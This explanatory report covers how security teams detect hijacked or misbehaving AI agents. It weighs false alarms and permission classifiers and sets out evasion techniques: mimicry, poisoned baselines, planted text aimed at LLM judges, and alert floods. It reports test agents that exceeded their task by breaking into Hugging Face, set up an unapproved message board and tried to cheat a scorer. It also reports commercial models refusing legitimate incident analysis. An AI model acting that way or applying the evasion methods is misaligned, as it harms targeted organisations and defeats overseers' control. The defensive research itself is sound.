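In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) looked for agents that employees run without their company's approval. They argue that behaviour alone causes such confusion because every agent has a behavioural twin, which is the same program connected to a service that isn't a language model. An agent keeps a connection open and runs commands, but so does a script that installs software packages.

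The researchers tested this with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, running each five times on one workstation. Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every harmless twin. The researchers' own program, Agent Detector, also identifies the remote service, partly from the computer's record of recently looked-up internet names. It flagged no twins and detected each agent in most of its five runs. But the record expires, so when a provider shared its addresses with other services, the program could identify the connection for only one to five minutes, and it detected an agent that worked intermittently in about one scan in three.

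A coding agent can similarly look like an intruder. Both may read stored passwords, connect to the internet and try a second tool when the first one fails. Elastic, another security vendor, points out that the parent program looks trustworthy while the commands it starts resemble a serious attack.

If an analyst learns that Codex ran a command, a human intruder becomes less likely, but Codex could still have been following planted instructions. A hijacked agent has the same signature and contacts the same provider as a harmless one, so a rule that exempts all approved agents would miss hijacks as well as remove the false alarms.

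### What security teams report

Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour-based security software, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents, while Abnormal AI reports that 46% are "not at all effective" at it. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. The survey recorded opinions and did not test baselines, so some of the confident teams may be mistaken.

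Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to extending their baselines. Just over half said they typically took at least four hours to get from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repairs. That figure covers all behavioural anomalies, including people signing in at odd hours, and is probably elapsed time rather than hours of work.

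*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey by Trellix, also a security vendor. Of the 600 security chiefs surveyed, 79% said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate.

### How many analysts would the alerts need?

The number of analysts a company needs on duty each day is

analysts = (alerts per day × minutes per alert) / (60 × hours each analyst spends on alerts)

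Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, attackers hijack ten of them, each alert takes ten minutes to read, and an analyst spends six hours a day on alerts. The table applies these illustrative figures to the error rates of three detectors in earlier tests.

| Detector | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Hours of reading | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | 0.89% | 9 | 89 | 16 | 2.7 |
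| AlignmentCheck with Claude, on AgentDojo | 3.8% | 9 | 380 | 65 | 10.8 |
| Combined regression, on AgentDrift | 19.2% | 8 | 1,918 | 321 | 53.5 |

All three catch roughly the same number of hijacks, but the last needs about 20 times as many analysts as the first. The average also doesn't show how long the difficult cases take. If five of SKYNET's 98 alerts took four hours each, those five would take 20 hours, longer than the first reading of all 98.

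Alerts that older tools raise about agents are a smaller burden so far. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), also published by Intezer, estimates that a typical organisation gets roughly 450,000 alerts of all kinds a year, or 1,233 a day. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 34 analysts. If 0.43% of them related to AI, reading those would take less than an hour a day. If AI-related alerts then rose by another 685%, they would take about seven hours a day, a little more than one analyst's working day.

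### Blocked tool calls in Claude Code

An alert can go back to the agent instead of to an analyst. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier blocks risky tool calls and returns the reason to the agent. A fast first stage flags suspicious calls, and a slower second stage reviews only those. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for three datasets.

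| Data | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% corresponds to about nine actions out of 52, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

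The 0.4% false-positive rate is per call, so if errors were independent, a session with 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false block. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without consulting the classifier. Anthropic does not specify whether the 10,000 calls included such actions. If they did, the rate among calls the classifier judged would be higher than 0.4%.

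A false block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in. If no user is available, it stops the process, which could waste hours of work on a long task.

The false alarm rate rises when harmless actions closely resemble forbidden ones. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling an old job when similarly named jobs belonged to other people. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it judged, or 31.9%. For service restarts, it blocked 13 of 40 safe actions. Developers rarely face such a high share of borderline cases, so these figures are stress-test results and don't estimate the rate in daily use.

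If a system instead asks the user to approve every risky action, the user may approve dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. To test whether users read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

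The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic has an interest in promoting auto mode. But neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions, which suggests that harmless interruptions make people worse at noticing dangerous ones.

Anthropic also graded harm in real sessions from 0 to 10. A 0 is a reversible change in the local workspace, a 7 is damage to a production system, such as deleted database rows, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. Actions graded 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. These rates cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so the rates for all sessions are presumably much lower. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their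 agents different work.

### When an alarm triggers containment

Containment goes further than blocking a call. It can mean isolating a computer, resetting a user's account or cutting off an internet domain. If the alarm is false, people who had nothing to do with it lose access to their systems.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how well language models choose what to contain. Each model played a security analyst in 40 simulated incidents. It could search logs, read emails and alerts, and take containment actions while an attacker progressed from a phishing email towards stealing data. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

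| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong target | Wrong-target share when the model acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they usually also took containment action against something harmless. They took between 46% and 63% of their actions without first fetching trusted evidence about the target.

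Barnes credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with better restraint because it waited until step 10.6 on average before acting, versus 4.1 for GPT-5.2, and had the fewest incidents with a wrong target. The last column suggests that it did better mainly by acting less often, since once it acted, it was about as likely as DeepSeek to include a wrong target.

Every incident contained a real attack, so the experiment measures the extra damage done while responding to one. It doesn't show what the models would do after a completely false alarm. The instructions listed the containment tools with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Newer models may also be more careful.

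Low precision makes automatic containment hard to justify, even if it always hits the intended target. At SKYNET's rates in the staffing example, there are about ten false alerts for every true one. Containing every flagged session would be worthwhile only if stopping one hijack prevented more harm than ten wrongful containments caused. That may be true of a short hold on outgoing mail, which someone can easily lift, but it's less likely to be true of containing a production server.

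Few organisations seem to automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope. In The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 11% of 418 respondents said they do, while 38% said they require a person's approval. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, is a vendor in this market.

### Alert budgets and grouping

A team can limit the burden of false alarms with an alert budget, setting the threshold according to how many alerts it can read. In the staffing example, two analysts can read 72 alerts a day, but SKYNET would raise 98. Dropping 26 at random would lose two or three of the nine detected hijacks. Raising the threshold should lose fewer if hijacks tend to score highest. A strict budget is riskier during an attack on many agents at once, because the real alerts alone could exceed it.

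Grouping combines alerts with the same cause. Codex's repeated download attempts set off several blocks in about ten minutes, and an analyst could review them as one event. Grouping would also have turned more than half of Intezer's "critical" verdicts into a single investigation.

But similar alerts can have different causes. Suppose a mail agent sends documents to 30 new addresses, of which 29 belong to new clients and one belongs to a stranger. If an analyst opens one harmless alert and closes the whole group, they miss the one about the stranger. Grouping alerts by agent and session as well as by rule would reduce that risk, but analysts would have more groups to read.

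### Better harmless examples

Another remedy is to train the detector on more varied harmless activity. Gelman and Bergeron did this for a command-line classifier in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*. Such classifiers usually learn harmless behaviour from simple, common commands, so they tend to mistake rare and complicated ones for attacks.

The two researchers ran anomaly detectors over about 50 million unique command lines a day throughout January 2025. They removed near-duplicates, then had OpenAI's o3-mini language model label the remaining anomalies. Human experts checked a week of results and found that its "harmless" labels were almost always correct. The researchers added these commands to the classifier's training data.

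| Training data | AUROC on commands from investigated incidents | AUROC on the following three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos's usual mix of sources | 0.614 | 0.998 |
| The same, with harmless anomalies | 0.894 | 0.999 |
| Labels from simple text rules | 0.707 | 0.999 |
| The same, with harmless anomalies | 0.769 | 0.999 |

The change barely affected scores on the later-weeks test because the classifiers were already close to perfect on it. The improvement appeared only on the harder commands that experts had labelled. A scaled-down version, which sampled 4 million commands a day, raised the first classifier's AUROC to 0.806 but did not improve the second's.

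Gelman and Bergeron say the extra data significantly reduced false positives, but they give no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how much the data would help at the strict thresholds a security team would use. The method could suit agents, whose harmless sessions also include many rare combinations of steps. But without a labeller that can recognise a hijack, attacks would enter the training data marked as harmless.

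### Feedback and suppression

Analysts can also correct the rules that waste their time. A Sophos rule more than five years old looked for a text-formatting trick in malicious scripts. Sophos narrowed the rule because coding agents had begun to write commands in a similar style. It argues that other rules should stay as they are, because decrypting a browser's stored credentials is risky whoever does it.

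Suppressing alerts broadly can hide the problems a team wants to find. According to Fishbein, agents running with their permission prompts switched off are both the largest source of false positives and the main security risk in her data. A team that silenced every alert about these agents would also lose its warning of that risk.

Low-severity alerts can also be signs of real attacks. Schonberg reports that, in a sample of more than 25 million alerts, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational. He estimates that a typical organisation misses about 50 threats a year this way. That implies about 5,000 confirmed incidents a year per organisation, so the definition of an incident is presumably broad. Intezer, which sells the investigation of every alert, benefits from this conclusion.

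Suppressing alerts also distorts the feedback used to train the detector. If nobody reads an alert, nobody can label it as a missed attack, and the next version learns from data in which the suppressed activity looks safe. Reading a random sample of closed alerts helps expose a bad rule, but it can't rule out rare attacks. Intezer's system closed about 59,600 AI-related alerts. If an analyst read 300 of them and found no attacks, up to 1% of all the closed alerts, or nearly 600, could still be attacks.

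## How can attackers evade detection, and what makes it harder?

Most of the detection rates so far come from tests in which the attackers did not adapt to the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works, or probes it to find out, and changes the attack to evade it. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only the evaluation of Praetor, a firewall for agents' tool calls, included adaptive attackers.

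Tests with fixed attacks can make agents look safer than they are. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), fixed attack texts hijacked undefended agents in a small minority of scenarios, but an attacker who adapted succeeded much more often against the same agents.

| What the detector relies on | How an attacker can exploit it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools in a familiar order | Stay within the normal pattern | Check the arguments and where their values came from |
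| Features that outsiders can write | Change those features | Use records that outsiders cannot write |
| One step or session at a time | Spread the harm out | Longer windows and running totals |
| A baseline learned from past sessions | Add misleading activity to the learning data | Reviewed updates and robust estimates |
| An LLM judge | Plant text that the judge will read | Restrict the judge's input |
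| People who read the alerts | Trigger too many alerts | Group alerts and limit each agent's activity |

### Mimicry

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined detectors that learn the usual order of a program's system calls, like the one Forrest and colleagues had built. In a mimicry attack, an intruder who controls a program imitates its normal behaviour closely enough to avoid an alarm while still doing harm. Wagner and Soto adapted an existing exploit so that pH, a detector from the same line of work, no longer detected it.

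Researchers found that almost all detectors that monitored system calls ignored the calls' arguments, so opening a shared library looked the same as opening the password file. An attacker could also use nearly every system call as harmless filler, so rules about the order of calls restricted the attacker less than they seemed to.

An agent detector that records only tool names also has the first gap. SKYNET does not read the text of arguments, and Zhang and colleagues found that it was weakest at detecting indirect prompt injections.

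Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows the detector's method and roughly what it treats as normal. That was reasonable for system software, because a program behaves much the same on every machine and an attacker can study a copy. An agent's baseline depends more on its owner's tools, instructions and users, so an outsider would probably find it harder to guess.

### Checking arguments and their origin

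The usual remedy is to check what a call does as well as which tool it uses. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built a dataset in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so a detector has to consider the arguments, the resource and the context. Their trained guard reduced attack success by 40% to 44% compared with only putting the policy in the agent's prompt, and it rejected fewer harmless calls. But more than half of the attacks that worked against the prompt still worked against the guard.

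Some tool-call arguments are too complex for a simple check. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that tests each call against formally verified rules. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. Because a shell command can contain a whole program, the system blocks it by default, which is safe but would make many coding agents useless.

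A malicious tool-call argument can also look harmless by itself, so Agent-Sentry checks where each value came from. An attacker who can only email the agent can choose an address to put in the message, but cannot change the record of where the agent found that address. However, many legitimate values also come from outsiders, which caused some of Agent-Sentry's false alarms.

### How Praetor works

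*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, which combines checks on the order of an agent's actions and on their arguments. Before deployment, Praetor turns harmless traces into an automaton, a map of the moves an agent may make.

Each state in the map consists of a tool and up to three tools the agent called just before it, so sending a message after "search, read" is a different state from sending one after "read, search". Praetor allows a move between two states only if it occurred in the harmless traces, and it drops states with too few observations.

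It then sets limits on the arguments for each permitted move:

- A number must lie between the lowest and highest values observed, with both ends widened by 5%. If past payments ranged from 10 to 50, the limits would be 9.5 and 52.5.
- A value from a fixed list must match one that the agent has used before.
- A piece of free text must have an embedding close to the centre of the earlier ones. The permitted distance is the largest one observed plus 0.05.
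- A sensitive value, such as a file path, must match an earlier value exactly if the operator has put that field on a list.

While the agent works, a gateway looks up each proposed call, checks its arguments, and then forwards or blocks it, with a median delay of 2.2 milliseconds. No language model makes the decision, so attackers have one fewer model to manipulate with planted text.

In harmless sessions, the mail agent also runs new searches after reading and sends messages after searching, so a detector might not flag the order of steps in the hijacked session. An exact-match rule for recipients would still block the message to the stranger, but it would also block the one to the new accountant.

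Dang tested Praetor with attacks from Agent Security Bench, a public collection. In three structured workflows, such as customer service, 79.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Aegis, a firewall that does not track the order of calls within a session, cut this to 12.8%, and Praetor cut it to 2.2%. Praetor did worse on more varied work, letting through 8.6% of attacks on a travel planner and 12.6% on a research agent. It also caused two of 100 harmless tasks to fail, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

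In the customer-service workflow, 42% of the attempts to steal data in several steps failed because they needed a tool that the agent never uses. A simple list of permitted tools would have stopped these too. The other 58% used a tool that the agent normally uses, but at the wrong point.

### Praetor against adaptive attackers

Dang ran three kinds of adaptive test. In the first, the attacker had seen some of the traces used to build the automaton. In the second, the attacker could make 100 attempts per target and learn each time whether Praetor allowed or blocked the call. The third tested only whether reworded text would pass the check on free-text arguments.

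| Test | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Attacker has seen 10% of the traces | 0.0% |
| Attacker has seen 50% of the traces | 0.3% |
| Attacker has seen 90% of the traces | 0.8% |
| Attacker can probe the gateway | 1.2% |
| Reworded text, free-text check only | 18% |
| Reworded text, exact match for sensitive fields | 0.4% |

The probing attacker recovered 88% of the permitted moves from each state, including those that lead to the most sensitive tools. A defender therefore can't rely on keeping the normal order of moves secret, even if each agent has its own baseline. The attacks still failed, because the arguments they needed were too far from normal ones.

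The reworded texts passed more often because their meaning stayed close to that of an accepted value, so their embeddings barely changed. Dang tried a more capable embedding model, but it helped little, and 16.5% of the texts still passed. Exact matching works much better, but the rate falls to 0.4% only if the operator lists every sensitive field. It stays at 18% for any field the operator forgets.

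Dang's explanation for the first test is less convincing than the test's results. According to the paper, even an attacker who has seen 90% of the traces misjudges the centre of the normal text values, because unusual values in the remaining 10% shift it. But Praetor's permitted distance has to cover those unusual values too, so if they shift the centre that far, the distance should also be large, which would give the attacker more room for error.

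All these tests used the customer-service agent, which has 15 tools and fairly repetitive work. Dang argues that 500 probes would also be too few, but tested only 100 per target. The result could differ for an attacker with more attempts or an agent with more varied arguments. The gateway keeps the agent in the same state after a blocked call, which lets an honest agent try again but also gives a probing attacker a fixed target. Pausing an agent after repeated blocks would help.

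### Features that the attacker writes

A detector is easy to evade if it relies on something an attacker can freely change. For example, the planted text that starts the attack can be almost any length, but the hijacked mail agent has to send the contracts to some recipient to steal them.

In AgentDrift, the average length of tool results was the most influential feature in the behaviour-only regression. Attacked traces had short results even at their harmless steps, so the pattern probably came from how the language model wrote the dataset. Abbasi and colleagues lengthened the planted text in every attacked test trace and left each detector's threshold unchanged.

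| Detector | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Combined regression | 77.1% | 3.3% |
| Sequence model | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Step embeddings | 79.6% | 53.1% |

The group tested only how the change affected the detectors' scores, not whether agents would still have obeyed the longer text, so the table doesn't give a success rate for real attacks. In AgentDojo, hijacked traces had slightly longer results than harmless ones, and the same change slightly raised the combined regression's recall. An attacker would therefore need to know whether a particular detector scores longer results as more or less suspicious.

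The simplest countermeasure is to leave such features out. Removing the two length features lowered the behaviour-only regression's AUROC by 0.11 to 0.22 in each held-out domain. The measured loss is large, but a defender could never have relied on that extra accuracy against an attacker who noticed the pattern.

Attackers also control the wording of their attacks. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a test in which false notes in an agent's memory claimed that the agent had already completed a safety step. One defence searched the notes for suspicious phrases, but it did no better than no defence against a language model that knew the list of phrases. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, at least 98% of the false notes succeeded.

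The alternative was to check whether the agent had carried out the step. That check let through none of the 300 false notes tried on each of three models, so the true pass rate for each model is probably below 1.3%. However convincing the note, the attacker could not create a matching record of execution. This is also a reason to use gateway or kernel logs instead of the agent's own account of what it did.

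### Harm spread over steps, agents or sessions

Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who splits a harmful task among several agents so that each step looks acceptable. SKYNET therefore scores the whole workflow. An attacker can also split a task across sessions, and a detector that starts afresh each session will miss it.

Longer windows help because small departures add up. Suppose a mail agent normally opens 10 messages per session on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and a hijack raises the average to 13. A single session with 13 messages has a z-score of 1, which is unremarkable. Over 25 independent sessions, the standard deviation of the average is 3/√25, or 0.6, so an average of 13 has a z-score of 5. That change is easy to detect, but only after 25 sessions, and someone has to store and link their records.

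Long patterns of steps need more data as well as more time. Dang varied the number of earlier calls that Praetor takes into account, using attacks that began with normal steps. Every attack succeeded with one earlier call, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. But looking back further made more sequences too rare to keep, so harmless tasks failed more often. Their failure rate was 2.0% with three earlier calls, 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five. Dang built these attacks to expose detectors that consider few earlier calls, so three calls may not be enough for other attacks.

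Detectors that consider earlier steps can also raise false alarms. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tests three defences against risks spread over several turns of a conversation, using 50 harmless tasks. ReDiR and ToolShield never refused a harmless step, but MAGE did so in three of the ten database tasks and two of the ten command-line tasks. With only 50 tasks, a defence that made no errors in this test could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 6%.

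A simpler way to evade detection is to repeat an allowed action. Reading a support ticket is normal for a customer-service agent, so Praetor may allow the agent to read a hundred in a row. Dang recommends limiting repeated calls and using a separate detector for unusual volume. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026), a review, also lists rate and budget limits as defences, but warns that they can cut short useful long tasks and can't reliably distinguish an attack from expensive but legitimate work.

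### Poisoned baselines

An attacker can also change what the detector is trained to treat as normal. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this in *ANTIDOTE* (2009), using a detector for traffic on large computer networks. Attackers who added moderate amounts of misleading traffic while the detector was learning substantially improved their chances of evading it later. The researchers' defence used robust statistics, which limit the influence of unusual data.

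In an invented example, a mail agent opens 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 messages in nine harmless sessions. One rule sets the threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations. A second rule uses the median plus 4.4 times the median distance from the median, which gives a similar threshold for ordinary data. An attacker then makes the agent open 30 messages in one session during the learning period.

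| Learning data | Threshold from the mean | Threshold from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Nine harmless sessions | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| The same nine and the attacker's session | 30.3 | 14.4 |

With the first rule, the attacker can now open 30 messages without an alert. The second threshold hasn't moved, but it would if the attacker controlled about half of the sessions, so robust estimates don't help when most of the learning data is bad. They also give little weight to legitimate but rare work, which can cause false alarms.

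A single planted value can widen Praetor's limits on arguments, because the limits for numbers come from the lowest and highest values observed and the permitted distance for text depends on the most unusual string. Dang assumes that the learning data contain no attacks and leaves poisoning out of the evaluation. Dang advises collecting the traces in an isolated environment with prepared requests. This keeps outsiders away, but prepared requests may not cover everything real users ask for, and the missing cases later become false alarms.

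### Reviewed updates

Updates give an attacker another chance to change the baseline. Praetor adds new behaviour to the baseline only after a person has approved it. Dang replaced 20% of an agent's tools to measure the effect on harmless tasks. With the old automaton, 24.0% of these tasks failed, compared with 3.8% after one update with 350 approved sequences.

Dang estimates that the approvals would take 8.75 hours, at 90 seconds per sequence. A reviewer might spot an unknown recipient in 90 seconds, but would probably miss a sequence that becomes harmful only when combined with another. People also get used to approving requests, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed. Dang did not test whether an attacker could get harmful behaviour approved.

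Good records make a bad approval easier to undo. Brömme proposes giving each rule in a baseline an owner, a version number, a record of who authorised it and the period when it applies. Each finding would include the version in force at the time. If someone later discovers a poisoned update, the company can restore the earlier version and recheck the sessions since the update.

Some systems let a language model make the updates. *Progent* (2025) describes one that restricts an agent's tool calls with policies and revises those policies during a task. *Progent* tested attacks on the revision step, with every proposed change approved automatically to imitate a careless user. Attack success rose only slightly. This is encouraging, but the test covered explicit policies, not baselines learned from traces.

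### Text that reaches the judge

Planted text can also mislead a language model that judges an agent. For this reason, AlignmentCheck withholds tool results from its judge, and Brömme proposes limiting what an analysing model can access.

A stricter approach is to fix the rules before the agent reads anything from outside. *Only What You've Signed up For* tests this approach against attackers who knew about the defence. When the researchers supplied the right policy for each task, no attack succeeded in any of the four groups of tasks. When a language model chose the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the others. The paper also cites an earlier study in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested, including some that used language models as guards.

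The perfect result depends on the right policy. Someone can write one for an agent that only pays invoices, but a general assistant gets requests nobody planned for. A model then has to choose the policy, which brings back some of the risk.

When a guard blocks a call, explaining why can help an honest agent correct its mistake, but it can also give an attacker useful information. In an example from *FORK* (2026), the explanation names the evidence needed to approve a payment. The agent goes looking for that evidence, and the attacker forges it. The project trains a guard to write messages that help honest users recover but reveal less to attackers.

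Praetor returns only a brief error, but an attacker probing it still worked out most of the permitted order from the pattern of blocks. Short messages slow an attacker down but don't hide the rules completely. Claude Code's auto mode instead tells the agent why it blocked a call. This may be one reason false blocks cause its users so little trouble, so a company that shortens the messages should expect more failed tasks.

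### Alert floods

An attacker who can't avoid triggering an alert may try to bury it among false ones. In the earlier staffing example, SKYNET raised 98 alerts a day, nine of them about real hijacks, and two analysts could read 72. If an attacker caused another 500 false alerts and the analysts picked which to read at random, they would read only about one of the nine.

Grouping alerts helps here too. If all 500 alerts came from sessions where agents had read the same planted message, an analyst could review them as one event, though a real hijack could still be hidden in the group. The system could also pause an agent after several alerts until someone has looked at it, instead of raising more. But an attacker could then easily stop an agent from working by triggering alerts, so pausing suits agents whose work can wait.

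Systems that send every sensitive action to a person are the easiest to flood. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) compares several defences on 38 harmless cases in which an agent's owner had authorised a change. Three defences sent every case to a person, and a fourth sent two-thirds. The paper's own system, TokenWall, sent none and let 97.4% of the cases through. The test therefore measures how much routine work each defence creates, but not how it would cope with a deliberate flood.

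Deliberate flooding seems to be largely untested for agent detectors. Praetor's evaluation, for example, leaves out attempts to overload the gateway.

### Does looking normal limit the damage?

Some defenders argue that mimicry is tolerable because an attacker who has to look normal can't do much. Wagner and Soto partly agreed, because a patient attacker has to wait until the harmful sequence would be acceptable, and with a precise baseline that may never happen. They also thought that an attacker could do only limited harm to the rest of a system without making system calls.

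Dang measured how tightly a baseline can confine a customer-service agent. The agent has 15 tools, but Praetor allows an average of only 1.8 at any one step. Of the 142 permitted paths, three end with reading the database. Dang also generated 1,000 attack sequences by joining harmful endings to normal beginnings. Only 14 matched a permitted path, and the checks on arguments stopped all of them. Because only 14 sequences tested those checks, the true share that would get past them could be as high as 23%.

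*Sapien* (2026) provides a broader test because it assumes that the attacker already controls the agent. The agent can make any sequence of calls that the policy allows, and the test measures how many of the attacker's goals it can still achieve. The test compares the policy with a simple list of the tools that each task needs.

| Benchmark | Goals blocked by a list of tools | Goals blocked by Sapien's policies |
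|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The two benchmarks differ because the attacks in Toolathlon use tools that the user's task also requires. About 75 of the 212 goals there remained possible even with checks on arguments and earlier steps. Staying within the rules therefore greatly restricts an attacker whose goal lies outside the agent's job, but is much less of a restriction when the goal is part of that job.

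In both benchmarks, more than four-fifths of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote, such as the text of a message or a file. Wagner and Soto gave an early example, a compromised mail program that silently changes a word in some of the chief executive's emails. A hijacked mail agent could likewise send a false summary to the right person, using its usual tools and steps. To catch that, a detector would have to compare the summary with the original messages, but a judge that reads those messages is again exposed to whatever an outsider has written in them.

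## Has monitoring caught real intrusions involving AI agents?

Monitoring has caught at least one serious intrusion by AI agents, but only after the agents had done most of the damage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Both companies had monitoring and later published accounts of the intrusion, so we can compare the signals each company had with how it responded.

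These agents exceeded their task without being hijacked by an outsider, so the case offers little evidence of how well monitoring detects planted instructions. It is more useful for understanding what happens to an alert inside a real organisation.

### How a test became an intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The research model's agents did most of the damage.

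Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, which the agents had set up on a package server, the internal machine they were meant to install software from. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

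OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so somewhere between 1% and 6% of them used the board.

### Who noticed, and how late

The delays in the table follow from the dates in the two companies' accounts.

| Date | Who noticed | Signal | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Two weeks after the first message | None reported |
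| June 27 | OpenAI's security monitoring | A scan of the internal network | One day after agents took control of the package server | Staff investigated but let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring | Trouble with the package server, which had crashed | Nine days after agents took control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face | Several security signals combined | Up to two days after the break-in | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
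| July 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual requests to systems that manage accounts and permissions | Eight days after the break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response.

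None of OpenAI's alerts was about the attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alert came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company describes no alert between July 8, when agents regained internet access, and July 19. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the company might have taken longer to discover its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it believed that an autonomous agent was responsible but did not know who was behind the attack or which model the agent used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

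On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package server and the agents' account with the outside service. Together, these records linked OpenAI's agents to the breach. OpenAI announced the link on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

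### What Hugging Face's monitoring did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's anomaly detection with finding the attack. A language model separates security signals from daily noise, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. The system resembles the layered detectors described earlier, except that it monitors servers and networks instead of an agent's trace.

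Hugging Face's later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is less flattering. According to a summary on noze's company blog, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the signals stayed unconnected, their severity was too low, and nobody had a full picture while the attack was under way. Both accounts could be true if the company connected the signals only near the end. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so the exact delay is unknown.

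The delay mattered because about 94% of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions came before July 13, the day the security team cut off network access, according to daily counts that noze reproduces. That total includes preparation on other companies' systems, which Hugging Face could not have seen at the time.

The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests weekend coverage was part of the problem.

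Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial language models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, and estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. A security team that uses an LLM judge could face the same refusals, so it should test the judge on real attack records before relying on it.

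### Missing records, missing alerts and missing responses

A company can detect an attack late because it didn't record the evidence, because no detector raised an alert on the evidence it recorded, or because people didn't respond properly to an alert. Each problem needs a different remedy, and this incident probably involved all three.

The evidence that telemetry was missing is mostly indirect. OpenAI is adding sensors to its research machines and setting a common standard for logging accounts, networks and administrative changes, so its earlier coverage was presumably uneven. Hugging Face had recorded the relevant traffic, but the agents had encoded it. According to noze, a plain search found only a quarter of the secrets in the logs. A detector that searches for readable text would have had the same problem.

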